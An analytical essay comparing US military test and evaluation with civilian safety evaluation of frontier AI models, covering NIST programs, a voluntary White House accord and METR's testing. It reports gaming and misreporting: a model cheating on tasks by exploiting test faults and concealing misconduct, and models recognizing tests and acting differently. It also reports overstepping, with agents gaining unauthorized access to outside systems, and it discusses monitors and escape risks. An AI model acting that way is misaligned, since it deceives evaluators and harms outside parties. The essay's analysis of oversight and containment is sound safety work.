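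NIST has not settled what "test, evaluation, verification and validation" (TEVV) means. Its *Outline* of a proposed TEVV standard left specific methods to an appendix because they were so varied and sometimes immature. Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models and datasets, welcomed this flexibility but objected to treating all evaluation as TEVV. It pointed out that benchmarks compare models with one another, and that safety evaluations stress-test systems under adversarial or high-risk conditions. The point about benchmarks is fair, since ranking ten models doesn't validate any of them for a particular use, but the one about stress tests is weaker because military TEVV already includes attacks on the system.

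In August 2026, NIST asked for public comments on its definitions in a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). The draft describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organization's objectives. This method is closer to military practice than a general benchmark is, because it starts with what the user needs.

Two other NIST projects concern the quality of tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments on a draft guide to testing language models and agents, and acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In July, NIST (2026) launched a program that tests models on hidden data. Data providers submit a dataset and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST plans to publish the scores on a leaderboard. The program began with three tests and results from one model.

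Hidden data in NIST's program stop developers from training on the answers, as does the independent test set in the department's 2024 manual. But the manual also requires the data to represent operational conditions. In NIST's program, how well the data represent real use depends on the provider, and a developer that expects a poor score can choose not to take part.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 changed the vocabulary again by directing agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in non-statutory documents, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On its website, NIST now dates its work on super intelligence to fingerprint systems of the late 1960s, so the new term isn't evidence of what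 a system can do.

### The same questions, different answers

The table compares US military testing with the evaluation of frontier models by US companies and institutions.

| Question | Military testing | Civilian safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What do testers examine? | A system and its operators, for a stated mission | Usually a general model, sometimes with tools, for many possible uses |
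| What counts as failure? | The system can't do its job, or isn't safe or secure enough while doing it | The model has a dangerous ability, misbehaves, or helps with harmful requests |
| Who tests? | Contractors, program offices and service test agencies | Developers, outside groups such as METR, and government institutes |
| What law compels it? | Statutes and binding department rules | No general federal requirement |
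| Who can stop release? | The milestone decision authority, and senior officials for some weapons | Mainly the developer |
| What do outsiders see? | Little, since the restriction of the annual test reports | Whatever developers and evaluators choose, or have permission, to publish |
| What happens after release? | Changes require more testing, though monitoring is uneven | The developer can monitor and update models on its own computers, but can't recall a model that others have downloaded |

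Richard and colleagues explain part of the difference with three nested levels: the model, which interprets information and chooses actions; the agent, which adds memory and tools; and the deployed system, which adds other agents, operators and their organization. Civilian evaluators mostly assess the model and the agent, while operational testers assess the deployed system. A result at one level may not hold at the next, so applying it there needs justification. For example, a model that can't plan a cyberattack alone might manage it with better tools, and a model that writes good plans might be useless to a headquarters whose staff can't check them in time.

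Military testers don't decide whether to field a system, whereas at a frontier AI company the same management can be responsible for building a model, testing it and deciding to release it.

### What the White House accord changes

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord has four layers of controls, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and assign a committee of independent board members to oversee the results.

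The accord is not legally binding. It sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, and does not name the auditors or specify what they must test. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It is too early to tell whether they will do so.

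The outside audit is the weakest layer compared with the military's arrangements. The company selects and pays the auditor, and there is no fixed list of tests, so the auditor has less protection from pressure than a service test agency that reports to the head of its service. The accord could still be useful, because a company that has publicly promised an audit may find it awkward not to have one.

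The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and California has a law on frontier AI safety. US regulators can also use existing federal law to act against companies after the fact. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

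In August, the federal government finalized a voluntary scheme for examining AI models before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that it tests advanced models' hacking abilities. A month later, the government had still not published the scheme, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials may have more power than the voluntary scheme implies. Around the time of METR's June report, The Decoder wrote that the US government was blocking Anthropic's Mythos 5. While the scheme is secret, outsiders can't tell which test results, if any, would lead officials to block a model.

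CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. It has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, and two former officials said its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress its findings, while others think that closer ties to the president could bring it more money and influence. Both could happen, which makes publication more important, because even a well-funded test office can't reassure anyone else if it reports only to the White House.

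### Problems that both fields share

Both fields have trouble with distribution shift, the difference between the conditions of a test and those of actual use. A vessel detector trained on summer photographs may fail in fog, and a model that refuses harmful requests in English may comply in a language that its developers hardly tested. NIST's hidden data can't solve this problem, because keeping test data secret doesn't change which conditions it covers.

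Weak specifications cause similar problems in military testing and AI evaluation. The patrol boat could satisfy an early version of its separation rule by never leaving its berth, and language models can earn a high score without doing the task. The boat's loophole was an accident of wording, but a capable agent can look for loopholes and find ones that nobody had imagined. The October 2026 federal guidance on AI incidents tells developers to expect agents to find and exploit such gaps frequently, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

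Military testers mostly use "emergent behavior" for the results of interaction between systems, such as two boats that wait for each other forever. AI researchers also use the term for abilities that appear as developers build larger models. Testers can look for interactions by putting systems together, but to find a new ability in a single model, they have to think of testing for it.

Both fields also use assurance cases, which AI developers usually call safety cases. A military case is mostly an argument that a system can do its job safely. For a frontier model, the simplest case is an argument that the model lacks the ability to cause a particular disaster. This argument is convincing only while the model is weak. Once the model has the ability, the developer has to argue that safeguards will work or that the model won't misuse the ability, and both claims are much harder to support with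 tests.

Both fields usually rely on human oversight as the last safeguard, but people can be too slow to intervene. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures might unfold faster than people could respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The October guidance therefore recommends shutting down misbehaving agents automatically, much as run-time assurance takes control of a boat without waiting for its operator.

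### When a system recognizes a test

Military trials usually test whether a system works under certain conditions. Testers assume that if they reproduce those conditions well enough, the system will act as it would in service. This is reasonable for a steering program that receives only distances and bearings, because those inputs don't indicate whether an approaching ferry is part of a test.

A language model may have such information, since the wording of a task, an implausibly convenient file or an empty company directory can all suggest a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, reported that over the course of an experimental training run at OpenAI, the model more often showed awareness of being evaluated.

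A model's awareness that it is being tested is a problem for testers only if it changes the model's behavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of cases that it takes to be real and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 20 percent of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehavior rate of 4 percent, which is fairly close to the true rate. If it recognizes 95 percent of tests, they will measure 0.25 percent, a twentieth of the true rate. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

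The reported increase comes from one experimental run, and other models may differ, so it is more a warning about where the trend could lead than proof that current tests are worthless. But evaluators may miss cases in which a model recognizes a test without saying so, because stated awareness is the easiest kind to count.

A system doesn't need humanlike awareness to behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015, US regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Engineers wrote that deception deliberately, but a trained model could develop the same pattern without anyone intending it, and reading its code would not reveal it.

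Military testers already face this problem with human subjects, as sailors who expect a planted fault watch more closely than they would on a routine patrol. As the department adopts language models for planning, its testers will have to consider whether the models can also distinguish an exercise from a war.

### What to do with a model that cheats

A model's behavior under test can complicate its evaluation, as METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

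The estimate depends almost entirely on how evaluators score those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The interval in the middle row is very wide because discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about an advanced model. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

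The patrol boat shows why no scoring rule is right for every purpose. Suppose that in 100 trial encounters, the boat passes the other vessel correctly 70 times, comes too close 10 times, and avoids the encounter 20 times by retreating to its berth. The success rate is 70 percent if the retreats count as failures, 87.5 percent if they are discarded, and 90 percent if they count as successes. A commander who needs the harbor watched should use the lowest figure, while a ferry captain who cares only about near misses could use the highest.

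METR's standard rule is suited to measuring how much honest work a language model can do. But it may understate danger, because finding a flaw in a test takes skill that could also help an attacker. Counting every cheat as a success may overstate it, since a shortcut in a test may have no counterpart in a real project. Evaluators should choose the rule before they see the results and publish the alternatives, as METR did. They should also describe their instructions to the model, because METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

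METR had no reliable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities, so it judged them from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. That conclusion is plausible, but the outside evaluation depended partly on the developer's own figures.

METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected the model cheating and concealing misconduct, and had shared incidents with METR, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR credits OpenAI in part for not training against the model's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. If developers punish a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to stop writing them down.

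A future model might have a clean record because it behaves better or because it hides misbehavior better. METR acknowledges this and says that tests before deployment can't determine which is true without deep access to a company's internal systems. Evaluators can partly address the problem by planting known misbehavior and checking whether the monitors catch it, as testers would plant faults to check the patrol boat's operators. If a monitor misses half the planted cases, its failure to find other misbehavior is weak evidence that there is none. Even a monitor that catches every planted case has been tested only on the kinds of misbehavior that someone thought to plant.

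### When company tests reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their evaluation programs. In the best-known case, a large number of AI agents gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face's platform. In others, Anthropic's test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, while the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

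The TechRadar article is an opinion piece by an executive of a security company, which may benefit from concern about such incidents. He counts roughly 30 disclosures by four companies between July and October, about half of which involved an outside party, and reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. A company that looks harder for incidents will have more to disclose, so any such count depends partly on the companies' choices.

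Military range safety is based on where a system could go if control failed, rather than where it is supposed to go. Safety staff keep people out of that area, make sure they can end the test without relying on the system itself, and may destroy a vehicle that strays. An AI agent's network connection is the equivalent of the range boundary. Under the same principles, someone outside the test team would have tried to reach the internet from the test machine before the run began, which would probably have exposed Anthropic's mistake.

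It would be less effective against agents that find a weakness nobody knew about. Staff at a test range can rely on distance, since a boat with fuel for 50 kilometers can't travel 500, but on a network one overlooked connection can lead almost anywhere. Safety staff testing powerful agents would therefore need to watch for escapes throughout the run and have a cutoff for power or network access that the agents couldn't tamper with.

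Much of this appears in the guidance that followed in October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (part of the Defense Department) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The National Law Review's summary lists risk assessments before training or evaluation, a decision by leadership to accept the risk, and ways to stop agents quickly. After an incident, developers should not restart until they have verified containment, for example by replaying the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it.

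AI companies' safety evaluation practices are voluntary, and a company's leaders decide whether the risk is acceptable, even though some of it falls on people outside the company. On a military range, safety staff can usually stop a test without the program manager's consent. Giving equivalent power to people outside an AI development team would be a bigger change than adding another checklist.

Military practice is an imperfect model too. The support boat that capsized in 2025 was part of a Navy experiment. Strict confinement can also spoil a test, as the Defense Science Board found at military ranges. This problem is particularly hard for AI evaluators because a sealed, artificial environment is safer but easier for a model to recognize as a test, while a realistic one may need connections that the model can misuse.

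The usual concern about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's incidents suggest that it may also behave worse, because a model that believes its targets are simulated may attack them more freely than it would attack real ones. Evaluators therefore can't rely for safety on whether the model thinks its setting is real or simulated, and have to make sure that a mistaken belief does no damage.

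### What each field could borrow

The strongest lesson for civilian evaluators is that their independence needs legal protection. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on nonpublic information. METR also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A legal right to publish findings, with trade secrets removed, would fix this weakness.

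An evaluator needs money, access and experienced people as well as a legal right to report. The Pentagon's operational test office has a basis in statute, but it still lost most of its civilian staff in 2025.

Civilian evaluators could also follow the military in tying approval to a stated use. A general model has too many uses to test each one before release, but a hospital or government agency that buys it has fewer uses to test. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI. Buyers can demand evidence without waiting for Congress, much as the navy can refuse to accept a boat. Buyers' demands won't help people who are harmed by a model that somebody else bought, so they can't replace tests for the most serious dangers.

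Military testers could in turn adopt alignment tests and chain-of-thought monitoring for agents such as those in Agent Network, along with clear rules for scoring runs in which an agent cheats. A planning agent might satisfy its instructions by exploiting a flaw in the simulator that scores its plans, and testers who looked only at the scores would reward it. These methods would add little to tests of the patrol boat's steering software.

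Military testers need to take care when borrowing from civilian AI safety evaluation, and the October definition of an incident is an example. It covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction from its operator or an attacker, and that break the operator's limits or escape oversight. It excludes actions that an enemy causes by tricking the agent with a planted document. This distinction helps developers find out whether the agent itself departed from its task. But a commander whose agent sends ships to the wrong place has a failure in either case, so military testers would need to record both kinds.

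Testers in either field can also learn only so much from the other, because neither field has solved the hardest cases. The department's manual leaves generative AI for later, and Richard and colleagues describe evaluating frontier models as an open problem for the companies that build them.

### Reliable systems and harmful uses

Critics can object that this testing misses the main danger, since even a perfectly reliable system can do harm if people use it for harmful purposes. A patrol boat that follows every order could help a government stop refugees from reaching a harbor, and improving its reliability would make it more effective at doing so.

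Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks it against its users' needs. Neither can show that those needs are legitimate. In the military, lawyers, commanders and elected officials decide that. The directive on autonomous weapons requires legal reviews as well as tests, but a weapon that passes both can still be used unlawfully.

Civilian evaluation covers part of the problem through safeguard tests, which measure whether a model refuses certain requests from its own users. These tests can put the two fields in conflict. A model that declines to help plan an attack might pass a company's safeguard test and fail the military's test of operational effectiveness, and both results could be accurate. The dispute between Anthropic and the department was partly a conflict of this kind.

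Tests can still help limit misuse once someone has decided what to forbid. Testers can check whether an armed boat's controls prevent it from firing outside its permitted area, whether its logs record who gave each order, and whether an operator can switch off either protection without being noticed. But a government that wants to misuse its own boat could order engineers to remove both protections.
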